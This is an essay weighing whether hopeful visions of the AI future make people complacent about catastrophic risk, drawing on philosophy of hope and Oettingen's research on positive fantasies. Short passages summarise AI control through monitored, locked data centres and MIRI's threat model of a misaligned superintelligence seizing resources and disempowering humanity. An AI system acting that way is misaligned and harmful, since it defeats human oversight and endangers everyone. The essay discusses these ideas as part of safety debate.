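# Whether positive visions of the AI future breed complacency about catastrophic risk

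## The worry and the visions it is about

A positive vision of artificial intelligence (AI) is a detailed description of a good future with advanced AI, in an essay, story, scenario or speech. Heads of AI companies, researchers and charities have all produced such visions, which tend to include cures for disease, great wealth, an end to drudgery, and more time for friends and art. Some people who fear that advanced AI could destroy civilization suspect that these visions breed complacency, because readers who have pictured a good outcome may feel the danger less, or assume that somebody has already dealt with it, and so fail to act. Others who are just as afraid of catastrophe think that hopeful visions are too rare, and that a movement able to imagine only disaster will lose its workers and public support.

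Both sides take the danger seriously, so their dispute is narrower than the public one between AI's enthusiasts and its critics. They disagree about how hopeful writing affects its readers and the organisations that pay for it.

### An essay, a scenario and an invented world

Rudolf and Florence wrote their essay, *Positive visions for AI*, for their own blogs and for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where people who worry about AI risk often post. They begin with AIs that handle tax forms and parcel returns on their owners' instructions, and robots that wash dishes and clean toilets. Later, AIs acting for a job seeker and an employer negotiate details that no recruiter has time for. Two countries in a dispute over land let their AIs simulate the war and agree on terms instead of fighting. In time AI speeds up every science, and the new wealth buys more energy and so more AIs,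 which produce more ideas. By the end, nobody needs to work for food or shelter, and people spend their days on crafts, games and each other. Rudolf and Florence look for precedents in the Victorian upper class and in Burning Man, a week-long festival where visitors build a temporary city in the desert.

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a scenario, meaning an account of the future as a dated sequence of events. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in July 2026 expressly as a recommendation and not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed some of the scenario's text, calls it a wish list and "a positive vision". In its summary, the United States and China agree to track down nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that inspectors from both countries can audit. They raise the permitted level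 of AI capability together, stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human minds, and use those systems to work on making anything stronger safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040; without the agreement it would have arrived in 2030. Along the way AIs cure diseases, and a yearly payment to every American rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

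In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, held a *Worldbuilding competition* in which entrants invented a world set in 2045 and worked out how its parts fit together. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, had to have existed for at least five years, with no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future had to look bright. Each entrant also supplied a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events for every year. The second prize went to "Meraki", by a joint team from two research centres, CSER and CFI. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* describes a system in the team's world named Cores, which is used almost everywhere and lets countries coordinate better than they can now.

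The good ending plays a different role in each of these. Rudolf and Florence say humanity could flourish if people can safely control their AI systems and build good incentives around them. The AI Futures Project tries to show the steps that would lead to a good ending. The contest's organisers made a good ending part of the rules.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of civilization-scale harm, including human extinction and the permanent loss of human control. Much of the fear comes from the unsolved problem of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

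Rudolf and Florence distinguish control, which means stopping a system from doing things one does not like, whatever it may be trying to do, from alignment, which means making it always try to do what one would want. If a company uses an AI to design medicines, engineers can control it by locking it into a guarded data centre, watching its actions and blocking the harmful ones. An aligned system would not attempt the harmful ones. Control works only while the guards can recognise and stop what the system does. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that locked data centres and constant monitoring could hold AIs at the level of top human experts but could not hold a superintelligence. Beyond some level of capability, then, safety depends on alignment, and Rudolf and Florence note that neither control nor alignment is technically solved.

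A further step in the argument is to explain why failure might be catastrophic and not merely expensive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established group that warns of extinction, holds that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, gather control and resources for them, and disempower or kill humanity on purpose or as a side effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sets out this position in a comparison of three influential texts about AI. Disaster could also come from how people use AI. Modern states need large, educated and reasonably prosperous workforces, and Rudolf and Florence point out that AI able to replace those workers could remove the reason to keep them educated and prosperous, "or to have people around at all".

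These fears reached a wide public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces the concern back to at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers raised it.

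By 2026 people were arguing over dates and treaties. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) reported the AI Futures Project's call to slow research so that superintelligence would not arrive before 2040. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Semafor that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks first. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismissed the idea. The matter is urgent to people who accept the timeline in *Introducing Plan A*, in which an uncontrolled leap in AI capability could come in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the passage from an ordinary world to one under a superintelligence might take a year or two.

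### How the hopeful side of the writing shrank

Early writers on AI described enormous benefits and enormous dangers together. Rudolf and Florence recall that the mathematician I. J. Good called AI the last invention humanity would need to make, while Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that machine intelligence would make humanity look feeble. Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to SL4, an internet mailing list. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people to warn of extinction. They discussed, and were aiming for, the settlement of the universe and an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve themselves at ever greater speed.

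As the technology came closer, the hopeful part of this writing shrank. Rudolf and Florence call this a paradox and offer reasons for it. People who thought extinction very likely focused on preventing it and had little effort left for describing what would follow. People who worked on policy kept quiet about futuristic benefits so as not to look strange to officials. And rapid progress in AI drew researchers towards concrete technical work on existing systems. Rudolf and Florence are working from recollection and do not count texts or compare decades, but their account does fit what MIRI has published more recently. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that in MIRI's 2025 statement, survival comes first and a better future can be considered only after it.

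Rudolf and Florence think that accelerationists took over the optimistic side of the AI debate. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the investor Marc Andreessen treats hopefulness as a moral duty in his 2023 accelerationist manifesto and labels people who urge caution "Luddites" or "communists". Once the best-known hopeful writing came from opponents of caution, people who worried about catastrophe had some reason to read any hopeful text as an argument for haste.

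Some people who worry about AI have recently returned to writing hopeful visions. Kokotajlo's group is the clearest case. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, millions of people read it, including the American vice president. A year later the same team wrote the ending it wanted. Whether hopeful writing does harm is therefore a practical question for people who accept the case for alarm and have to decide what to publish next.

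### The worry as three claims

People usually express the worry as a single feeling that talk of utopia is dangerous, but it contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

*The urgency claim* is that positive visions lower the sense of danger. An opinion writer for the website illuminem argues that most people want to believe things will work out in the end, and that this makes them complacent. He offers examples from religion, politics and television, but no measurements. One text that could have this effect is *You will be OK*, which Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, addressed to young readers of LessWrong, a forum where many members expect disaster from AI. Barak thinks AI will most likely improve life for the great majority about as much as industrialisation did. In a note added on 1 January 2026, he wrote that the title was not a guarantee against a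 catastrophic outcome. Anyone who accepts the urgency claim will expect readers to remember the title and forget the note. One commenter objected instead that Barak had not engaged with what young people are actually afraid of.

*The solved-alignment claim* is that visions treat the hardest problem as already solved. The rules of the 2022 contest deliberately come close to this, since they barred entrants from describing a world where AGI had escaped control. Critics worry that a writer will slide from "if alignment succeeds" to "when alignment succeeds" and then spend every remaining page on the benefits. A vision can avoid this. In Plan A, billions of AI researchers work on alignment for years, and the Meraki team had to explain how its world avoided a reckless race to build AGI.

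*The diversion claim* is that visions draw attention, money or talent away from work that reduces the risk. This could happen even if every reader stayed as frightened as before. The Future of Life Institute is a possible example, because it called for the pause in 2023 and also funds projects that imagine hopeful futures. The projects listed in its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* include the worldbuilding contest, a screenwriting competition, a podcast, a hackathon and a course. Each took money and staff time that the institute might have used otherwise, though not necessarily on safety research.

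### The two replies

One reply is that hope sustains long work. Alignment may take decades, and few people keep up a task that long only to prevent something. The Future of Life Institute defends its spending on the grounds that positive stories foster the optimism and determination people need to get past obstacles. Rudolf and Florence put more weight on direction, since people who want to cooperate need a common target. *Introducing Plan A* similarly offers its scenario as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask where a politician's AI proposal is meant to lead and whether that outcome is better than Plan A's. Scientists outside AI safety also feel the lack of a positive vision. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* begins by saying that many researchers find it harder than before to be optimistic about AI, and it lists present-day reasons, including deepfakes,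 more deadly warfare and the industry's demand for energy.

The other reply is that hope prevents fatalism, the belief that what one does will make no difference to the outcome. *Introducing Plan A* describes its author's own near-despair over a year or two, when an uncontrolled race seemed to lead to oligarchy or extinction and a general halt to technology seemed ruinous as well. Plan A gave him a course between the two. Fatalism can also be cheerful. Rudolf and Florence quote an accelerationist leader who tells his followers that nobody can stop the acceleration and that they "might as well embrace it". A vision in which people's choices matter is a reply to this kind of fatalism too.

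Rudolf and Florence add a more literal argument. Current AI systems learn from text, including what people write about AI, so a literature only about AI disasters might help produce an AI that behaves accordingly. They offer this as a possibility and have no experimental evidence for it.

Neither reply contradicts the three claims outright. The same essay could keep a tired researcher working and persuade her neighbour that there is nothing to worry about.

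### What would count as evidence

The direct test of the urgency claim is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to read a hopeful text about AI, a warning, or something unrelated, and then ask how serious the danger seems. To support the claim, readers of the hopeful text must worry less than readers of the unrelated one, because any difference from the warning group may be due entirely to the warning. Even then, lower worry isn't complacency if people still sign petitions, donate and vote as they would have otherwise, so measures of action count for more than ratings. Surveys that find optimists less worried are weak evidence, because people choose what they read and where they work. A second commenter on Barak's post claimed that AI laboratories select strongly for optimists. If so, their staff's optimism shows little about the effect of hopeful essays.

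The solved-alignment claim calls for a close reading of the visions, to see whether each writer states alignment as a condition, explains how people achieve it, and says what happens if they fail. This doesn't establish what the writer believes. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, one author from the worldbuilding contest called it "extremely contrived" that people handle AGI well at the speed of his own story, and put the real chance of survival at that speed below a fraction of a percent. Finding out what readers conclude requires asking them afterwards whether they think the problem is solved.

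Testing the claim that positive visions divert people and money from safety work would require budgets, hiring records and working hours, along with a credible account of how those people and that money would otherwise have been used. If a company publishes an optimistic essay and then cuts its safety staff, the essay may not have caused the cuts, because commercial pressure could explain both. The claim would be stronger if a funder had moved a grant from alignment research to storytelling, and weaker if visions had brought in donors and recruits who had ignored the warnings. The amounts also matter, since a screenwriting prize cannot take much money from a field whose budget is many times larger.

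Testing the reply about long work requires studies that follow researchers for years and record their hopes at the start, because people become hopeful when their projects go well. The reply about fatalism depends on efficacy, the belief that one's own or society's actions can reduce a danger. It gains support if a hopeful text raises efficacy and readers then do more about the danger. If readers become more hopeful but do less, the reply fails and the urgency claim gains support.

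## Complacency, optimism, hope and fatalism

Readers who worry less after reading a hopeful essay are complacent only if they should worry more and could have known that. In arguments about AI, people confuse complacency with optimism, hope and fatalism, although a person can have any of these without the others.

### What complacency requires

Jason Kawall's *On Complacency* (2006) starts from dictionary definitions of complacency as self-satisfaction, sometimes combined with unawareness of a danger or deficiency. He thinks these definitions are too broad. Someone who has done well may be satisfied with good reason. A generous donor may be satisfied and unaware that an employee of the charity has embezzled her money, but she is not complacent, because she had no reason to suspect it.

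Kawall's own definition has four parts, and each produces the next. The person overestimates how well she is doing at something, and the error is her own fault because she ignored available evidence or failed to draw the obvious conclusion from it. The overestimate makes her more satisfied with herself than she should be. Her satisfaction weakens her desire or sense of obligation to improve or to keep up what she already does. As a result, she makes too little effort, or makes enough only for some outside reason. If any part is missing, some other word fits better. Kawall imagines a wealthy woman who is absurdly proud of giving $1,000 to charity in a year. She is vain but not complacent, because her pride inspires her to give $1,500 the next year.

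Kawall counts a person as complacent even if she does everything she should, provided she does it only under compulsion or to impress others. By that standard, company managers would be complacent if they wrongly thought they had already done enough and ran thorough safety tests on an AI system only because a law required it, though the public would still benefit from the tests.

Kawall defines complacency by a person's estimate of her own performance, whereas the worry about positive visions mostly concerns people's estimate of the world. Someone who has just read an essay about cured diseases does not usually think she has made AI safe. Two of Kawall's variants of complacency can still apply to her. In the first, a person knows exactly how little she is doing but underestimates how much the situation demands, like a rich man who gives a dollar after a disaster and believes he owes no more.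 A vision that makes the danger look small could mislead a reader in this way. In the second, which is rarer, a person never considers whether she is doing enough. For example, she loves a green space in her city and hears that developers hope to build on it, but it does not occur to her to get involved. A reader absorbed in a picture of a safe world could overlook the danger in the same way.

Kawall also uses the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's example of a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. Doubts about the ship trouble him, but he tells himself that it has survived many storms and will surely survive this trip, until he sincerely believes it. Kawall calls this hypocritical complacency, because the owner has talked himself out of a doubt he had. An owner who never had the doubt would be purely complacent. An AI developer could reason like Clifford's shipowner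 by pointing to earlier models that caused no catastrophe.

Kawall does not settle how much effort is enough. He suggests that a practice such as professional basketball sets some of the standards and a person's own commitments set others. People have not agreed on a standard for AI risk, so anyone who calls another person complacent about it is assuming an answer to the disputed question of how large the danger is. Doan (2014), in *Climate change and complacency*, argues that existing philosophical accounts cannot clarify what it means to be complacent about climate change, and sketches an alternative. AI is at least as difficult a case, because few people have a record on it that they could overestimate, as a player could overestimate their shooting percentage.

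### Resignation and fatalism

Other failings also lead to inaction, and Kawall distinguishes them by their causes. An apathetic person does not care about the project. A weak-willed person cares, knows she is falling short and feels guilty about it. A resigned person also cares, but is at fault for believing that further effort is bound to fail. Someone who saw only their inaction could not tell these people from complacent ones. The difference matters to anyone trying to get them to act, since a frightening warning might rouse a complacent person but strengthen a resigned person's belief that nothing will help.

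Fatalism is the belief that one's actions make no difference. It is close to the belief that makes a person resigned, but it implies no blame. A fatalist can be right, since a passenger in a falling aircraft, for example, usually can't change the outcome. Fatalism also differs from pessimism, the belief that a bad outcome is likely. A doctor who gives her patient a one in ten chance of recovery, and thinks the patient would have no chance without treatment, is a pessimist but not a fatalist. A fatalist can also be an optimist, like the accelerationist leader whom Rudolf and Florence quote.

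People can be fatalistic about their own actions or about everybody's. A voter may think that governments could control AI if they tried, but that nothing she does will affect whether they try. A story in which the great powers cooperate could strengthen her faith in governments and still leave her as passive as before. Experimenters therefore need to ask about both personal and collective efficacy.

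The philosopher William James described a position between optimism and pessimism that he called meliorism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), the meliorist treats the salvation of the world as possible but not inevitable. On this view, what people do can affect the outcome.

### Optimism and the standard account of hope

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses optimism as wanting an outcome and believing it is either more likely than not or more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is an optimist on the first reading, but a pessimist on the second if her colleagues put it at 2%. She may also think the danger urgent, since few people would board a ship with a 20% chance of sinking.

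Hope requires less than optimism. On the standard account in philosophy, to hope for something is to want it and believe it possible. In J. P. Day's 1969 version, the person need only give the outcome some probability, however small. R. S. Downie had excluded outcomes that are certain, so the probability must lie above zero and below one. A person can therefore hope for a cure she does not expect.

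Critics have two main objections. The first is that two people can want the same thing and estimate the same odds, yet one hopes and the other despairs. Philosophers often illustrate this with two cancer patients in a drug trial that has less than a 1% chance of curing them. One is sustained by the thought of being the exception, while the other dwells on how slim the chance is. The second objection is that wanting something and thinking it possible do not explain why hope keeps people going when the odds are poor.

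Philip Pettit answers the second objection by describing substantial hope as acting as if the desired outcome were going to happen or had a good chance of happening. He compares it with precaution, which is acting as if a feared outcome were going to happen. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people typically judge their actual chances good enough to try, without pretending that those chances are better than they are.

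If Pettit is right, the effect of hope depends on what a person hopes for. A researcher who acts as if her alignment experiment will succeed carries on with it, but a minister who acts as if advanced AI will turn out well has a reason to skip the precautions. On Martin's view, neither needs to change her estimate of the danger in order to hope, which makes hope much easier to combine with vigilance.

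Martin adds two elements to the standard account of hope. The hopeful person treats the odds as permitting certain activities, and she treats her attraction to the outcome as a reason to engage in them. These activities include working towards the outcome, fantasising about it and enjoying the anticipation, so a person could meet Martin's conditions without doing anything to bring the outcome about. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale object that Martin makes hope too reflective, since people sometimes have hopes they consider unjustified.

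Other philosophers, including Victoria McGeer, tie hope more closely to agency, the capacity to act on the world. The psychologist Charles Snyder included this link in his definition of hope, the most influential in psychology. He considered people hopeful if they believed they could pursue their goals successfully and could see ways to reach them. Plan A describes such a route year by year, while a portrait of life after the problems are over does not. Two visions with the same happy ending could therefore give a reader very different amounts of hope in Snyder's sense.

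### Bloch and Adorno on picturing a better world

The German Marxist Ernst Bloch (1885–1977) made hope the centre of his philosophy. *The Principle of Hope*, which he wrote mostly in exile in the United States, divides daydreams into those that are mere escapism, or "booty for swindlers", and those in which the dreamer refuses to accept the bad that exists. Bloch considered fraudulent hope one of the greatest enemies of the human race and genuine hope its most dedicated benefactor.

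In his 1961 inaugural lecture at Tübingen, Bloch asked whether hope can be disappointed. According to Berghahn (2011), in *The Temptation of Hope*, he answered that of course it can. He said that naive optimism is easily disappointed and that the accidents of history can frustrate even a well-founded hope, though people who hold such a hope then become wiser and correct their course. In a 1964 radio conversation with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, Bloch said that hope is not confidence and that "if it could not be disappointed, it would not be hope". He also called hope a consciousness of danger. Someone who hopes in this sense cannot be complacent about the outcome she hopes for, because she keeps in mind that it may not happen. But this follows from how Bloch uses the word, and it doesn't show whether a given essay gives its readers this kind of hope or the fraudulent kind.

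In *Something's Missing*, the English version of the conversation, Bloch and Adorno also discuss whether anyone should describe utopia. Adorno thought not, because he wanted to guard against the false utopia "that can be bought". He held that people can know what is wrong with the world without knowing what the right one would look like. Bloch agreed that an author who portrays a perfect society in a book makes it seem partly achieved, "as if the day were already there". His complaint resembles the solved-alignment claim, which came some sixty years later.

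Adorno then conceded that if nobody may say what a better society would be like, the wish for one fades, and people keep the machinery but forget what it was for. He thought something like this had happened to socialism in Eastern Europe, where the idea of utopia had vanished and a new ideology of domination was taking its place. Bloch thought Marx had been right to say little about the future society, because the socialists of his day had far too many dreams, but that his followers kept warning against such dreams after the excess was gone. If Rudolf and Florence are right that worried people have largely stopped writing about good futures, Bloch's reasoning favours writing some.

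Neither philosopher measured how utopian books affect readers, and Bloch's life gives some reason for caution. He thought that genuine hope must rest on real tendencies in the world, yet he supported Stalin's show trials of 1937–1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*. Believing that a hope is well founded evidently doesn't protect a person from fraudulent hope.

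### Four cases

A surgeon can expect every operation to go well and still count the instruments, confirm the patient's name and check the blood supply. If she does this for the patient's sake, she is optimistic but not complacent. If she wrongly thought herself too good to need the checks and made them only because the hospital insisted, she would be complacent, even though a colleague watching her would see no difference.

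A pessimist who does nothing about AI risk isn't complacent, because he is not satisfied with anything. If he cares about the outcome but has never looked for something useful to do, he is resigned in Kawall's sense. If he has looked hard and found nothing, he is a fatalist with a reasonable belief. Oddly, the standard account of hope may also count him as hopeful, if he wants things to go well and thinks there is a 5% chance they will. Pettit and Martin add further conditions partly to avoid such results.

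The third person is calm about a danger, does little about it, and is right that the risk is tiny. She has not underestimated what the situation demands, so she does not meet Kawall's first condition for complacency. She may have reached her estimate carefully or by luck, and if it was luck she may deserve criticism for carelessness, but not for complacency. People who call a calm AI researcher complacent therefore have to show that the risk is higher than he thinks, because his calm alone doesn't prove it. Nor does an experiment prove complacency by showing that a hopeful essay lowers people's worry, since the essay corrected a mistake if they were worrying too much beforehand.

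A campaigner may work for an AI treaty that she thinks will probably fail. She hopes for the treaty on any of these accounts, but she isn't optimistic about it. She isn't a fatalist either, because she believes her work raises the odds. Pettit would say that she acts as if the odds were better than she thinks, and Martin that she considers the odds as she sees them good enough to justify the work. Martin's description seems closer to how such people talk, and it doesn't require her to fool herself.

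### The worth of a safety effort

Simple arithmetic separates the ways a vision could change a person's reason to act. Let V be the value of a good future, r the risk of losing it to a catastrophe, and s the share of that risk that a safety effort would remove. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is V × (1 − r) without the effort and V × (1 − r × (1 − s)) with it. The effort is worth the difference, V × r × s.

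If the future is worth 100 without a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the future is worth 80 on average. An effort that removes a quarter of the risk lowers it to 15% and raises the average to 85, so the effort is worth 5. Each later row of the table changes this first case.

| Change | Value | Believed risk | Share removed | Worth of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | a quarter | 5 |
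| The good future looks twice as valuable | 200 | 20% | a quarter | 10 |
| The risk looks half as large | 100 | 10% | a quarter | 2.5 |
| Both of these at once | 200 | 10% | a quarter | 5 |
| The effort looks twice as effective | 100 | 20% | a half | 10 |
| Nothing seems to help | 100 | 20% | none | 0 |

A vision that persuades readers only that the future could be splendid gives them more reason to protect it, though it also makes delay a greater loss. The claim that positive visions reduce urgency therefore has to be about how large readers believe the risk is. A vision weakens their reason to work on safety if it shrinks the perceived risk by a larger factor than it increases the value they place on the future. An essay that doubles that value for a reader would have to cut the risk she perceives by more than half to leave her with less reason to act than before.

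A fatalist believes that acting removes none of the risk, so neither a better future nor a greater danger makes acting more worthwhile. Pessimism about the risk alone makes acting more worthwhile, since the effort that was worth 5 is worth 20 at a believed risk of 80%. Acting can be worthwhile even when a person expects little success. If the campaigner puts the risk at 80% and thinks she has a one in twenty chance of halving it, the expected share removed is 2.5%, and her work is worth 2.

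These sums assume that an effort removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is. Some efforts may instead remove a fixed number of percentage points. An effort that takes five points off the risk is worth 5 whether the risk starts at 20% or at 10%, so a reassuring essay would not weaken the case for it. Now suppose that making the effort means giving up something worth 3 in the same units. Someone who believes the risk is 20% should make the effort, and someone who believes the risk is 10% and that the effort removes a fixed share of it should not. The second person is right to hold back if the true risk is 10%, but Kawall's charge of complacency starts to fit if it is 20% and she had good evidence of that.

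In these terms, the solved-alignment claim is an extreme case of lowered risk, because a reader who thinks the problem is solved sees no danger left to remove. The diversion claim involves none of the three terms. A foundation's directors could value a safety project at 5 both before and after reading a vision, and still spend the money on a film.

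## Whether picturing success reduces effort

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg, has argued since the early 1990s that people who daydream about succeeding at something work less hard for it. Her studies deal with job offers, exam grades and surgery, not AI. They are relevant to positive visions of AI because the effect she describes could lead people to do less about a danger even if they are as worried about it as before.

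### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

*The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) separates two ways of thinking positively. An expectation is a judgement of how likely a desired future is, based largely on how the person has done before. A positive fantasy is a stream of enjoyable images of that future, with no estimate of how likely it is. Optimism means expecting a good outcome, so someone can be optimistic without daydreaming, or daydream about something they think unlikely.

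Oettingen and Mayer measured both expectations and fantasies in four groups of people and followed up later. In one group, 83 male students in Munich who were near the end of their degrees estimated their chances of finding an adequate job and reported how often they had positive and negative thoughts about starting work. Two years later the researchers reached 40 of them. Students with high expectations had received more job offers, while those with more positive fantasies had received fewer offers, earned less and sent out fewer applications. On a scale from −1 to 1, the number of offers correlated at −0.39 with positive fantasies when expectations were held constant, and at 0.41 with expectations when fantasies were held constant.

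The other groups were 83 American students with a crush on somebody, 117 psychology students about to sit a midterm exam, and 51 German patients awaiting a hip replacement. Participants finished incomplete scenes in their own words, such as one in which their crush walks into a classroom and looks for a seat, and then rated how positive their endings felt. Among the students with a crush, those with more positive endings were less likely to have started the relationship five months later (−0.23). Psychology students with more positive endings improved their grades less (−0.16), and patients with more positive endings had stiffer hips two weeks after the operation (−0.43), as judged by physiotherapists. High expectations went with better results in every group.

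Without the adjustment for expectations, however, the correlations for romance and for grades both shrink to −0.10, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The hip study is the best evidence of the four, because the link between fantasies and poor recovery held after Oettingen and Mayer allowed for sex, weight and the state of the hip before surgery. But the fantasies may not have caused the poor recovery, since a patient who dreads the exercises may daydream to avoid thinking about them.

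Two raters also scored how far each of the patients' stories idealised the recovery. Their scores did not predict recovery, but the patients' own ratings of how positive the images felt did. If the same holds for AI essays, nobody can tell from the text alone how a vision affects effort, because the effect depends on what readers feel as they imagine it.

### From enjoyment to lower energy

Oettingen's explanation is that the body mobilises energy when a person expects to make an effort. In an idealised fantasy, success has already come or comes smoothly, so the person expects no effort. She enjoys the success as if she had it and relaxes, as people do after an achievement. She also pictures no obstacles, so she doesn't plan for them. When the real task is hard, she has less energy for it and is less prepared. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) add that the daydream doesn't satisfy the need behind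 it, and they limit their claim about reduced effort to goals that are challenging to reach.

In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) ran four experiments with randomly assigned students to test whether such fantasies lower energy. Two of the experiments measured energy by systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries after a heartbeat, which rises when the heart contracts harder to prepare for a demanding task. In one, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined everybody admiring them, and half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Blood pressure fell by 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the type of fantasy accounted for about 2% of the variation between the women.

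The other blood-pressure experiment gave a clearer result. Eighty students who had gone without food and drink for four hours ate salty crackers, and then half of them drank as much water as they liked. Each student read and imagined a short scene, either of getting an A in an exam or of drinking a glass of iced water. Among students who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.1 after the exam scene and by 1.6 after the water scene. Among those still thirsty, it fell by 4.5 after the water scene and did not fall after the exam scene. Kappes and Oettingen concluded that a fantasy drains energy when it meets a need the person feels at the time. Since these students imagined a scene somebody else had written, readers of an essay could in principle respond the same way.

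In the remaining two experiments, students rated their own energy. In one, 50 students imagined either winning a $200 essay prize or failing to collect it, and those who imagined winning felt less energetic. In the other, 49 students imagined either that everything in the coming week would go really well or simply the coming week. The first group felt less energetic immediately afterwards. A week later, 40 of the students came back and rated how the week had gone on seven-point scales, with the first group giving it 5.7 and the second 6.6. This is the only one of the four experiments with results from outside the laboratory, and its measure is doubtful because one question asked how close the week had come to what the student had imagined. A student who had imagined a perfect week would probably find an ordinary one disappointing, however hard she worked.

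### Imagining a crisis already solved

*Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded* (Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen, 2013) reports experiments in which the imagined future was a public good. In the first two, participants read a newspaper article about people in Sierra Leone who had no access to pain medication. Some then imagined the crisis as solved and let their thoughts run on the most positive thing about that outcome. The comparison group described the solved crisis factually in the first experiment and crossed out letters on an unrelated attention test in the second. In the third, 172 American adults did the fantasy or the factual task for flooding after Hurricane Irene, which had struck three days earlier. Everyone then received either a large or a small request for help.

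| What the researchers asked for | After the fantasy | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 5% agreed | 29% agreed |
| $1 | 75% agreed | 55% agreed |
| Weekly volunteering, little progress made so far | 0.06 hours | 0.64 hours |
| Weekly volunteering, much progress made so far | 0.56 hours | 0.58 hours |
| 60 minutes of watching advertisements to fund sandbags | 45% agreed | 65% agreed |
| 5 minutes of the same | 91% agreed | 84% agreed |

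The fantasy reduced help only when the request was large. None of the differences for small requests was statistically significant, so the higher figure for $1 may be due to chance. The first experiment had about 20 people per group, so the $25 result comes from one person agreeing after the fantasy and six agreeing in the comparison group. The difference for the 60-minute request missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

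People who had fantasised also tended to call the 60-minute request too demanding. Kappes and colleagues caution that they asked about this only after participants had decided, so the answers may be excuses. They also suggest another possible explanation, that in an ideal world somebody else solves the problem. If fantasising does make helping seem more demanding, it could reduce effort in a different way from the one the urgency claim describes. A person could still believe that a safety effort is worth 5 units, as in the earlier arithmetic, but refuse to help because the burden seems to have risen from 3 to 6.

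### Hopeful language and economic decline

Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, extended the idea from individuals to a whole country. They used a computer program to score each text by the share of positive-emotion words minus negative ones, plus the share of future-tense words minus past-tense ones, with each share first put on a common scale. In 99 *USA Today* articles about the financial crisis, one a week from August 2007 to June 2009, higher scores were followed by larger falls in the Dow Jones index the next week and accounted for about 7% of the variation in its movements. In the 21 presidential inaugural addresses from 1933 to 2009, higher scores were followed by worse growth and employment over the next four years and accounted for about 30% of the variation.

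The Association for Psychological Science's *Idealistic Thinking Linked With Economic Slump* quotes the researchers' conclusion that a "cultural climate of positive thinking" may contribute to a downturn. The evidence is thin. Nobody measured the effort of investors or workers, which is the proposed link between positive thinking and economic decline. Word counts are also a crude measure of fantasy, and for the newspaper articles the word-counting program's scores correlated only 0.49 with human raters' scores.

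Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 inaugural address suggests another explanation. His lines about risen taxes and fallen incomes count as negative and past-tense, and he spoke near the bottom of the Great Depression, when the economy had a lot of room to recover. A president who takes office in good times has more reason to sound cheerful, and the economy has less room to improve. Sevincer and colleagues found that the economy's course over the previous four years did not predict a speech's tone. But that is a measure of change, and an economy can be very weak on inauguration day whether it has been growing or shrinking.

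### Mental contrasting

Instead of picturing only success, Oettingen recommends mental contrasting, in which a person imagines a wished-for future and then the obstacle to it in her present life. For example, a student who wants to start a charity project pictures the satisfaction of doing meaningful work and then pictures having no idea how to begin.

Researchers in this field hold that it matters whether people picture the wish or the obstacle first. If the student pictures her wish first, she sees her ignorance as an obstacle to the project and connects it with a remedy, such as looking up how others have done it. If she starts with her ignorance, it is only an unpleasant fact about her, and the daydream that follows may be a relief from it. In Oettingen's experiments, people who started with the wish adjusted their commitment to their chances of success, but those who started with the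 obstacle did not.

Contrasting strengthens commitment when a person thinks she is likely to succeed and weakens it when she thinks she is likely to fail, which saves her from wasting effort. Sevincer, Busatta and Oettingen (2014), in *Mental Contrasting and Transfer of Energization*, found that the energy from contrasting, again measured by blood pressure, can carry over into an unrelated task. Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, report the same link between expectations and commitment when people contrast a feared future with a pleasant present that keeps them from acting on it.

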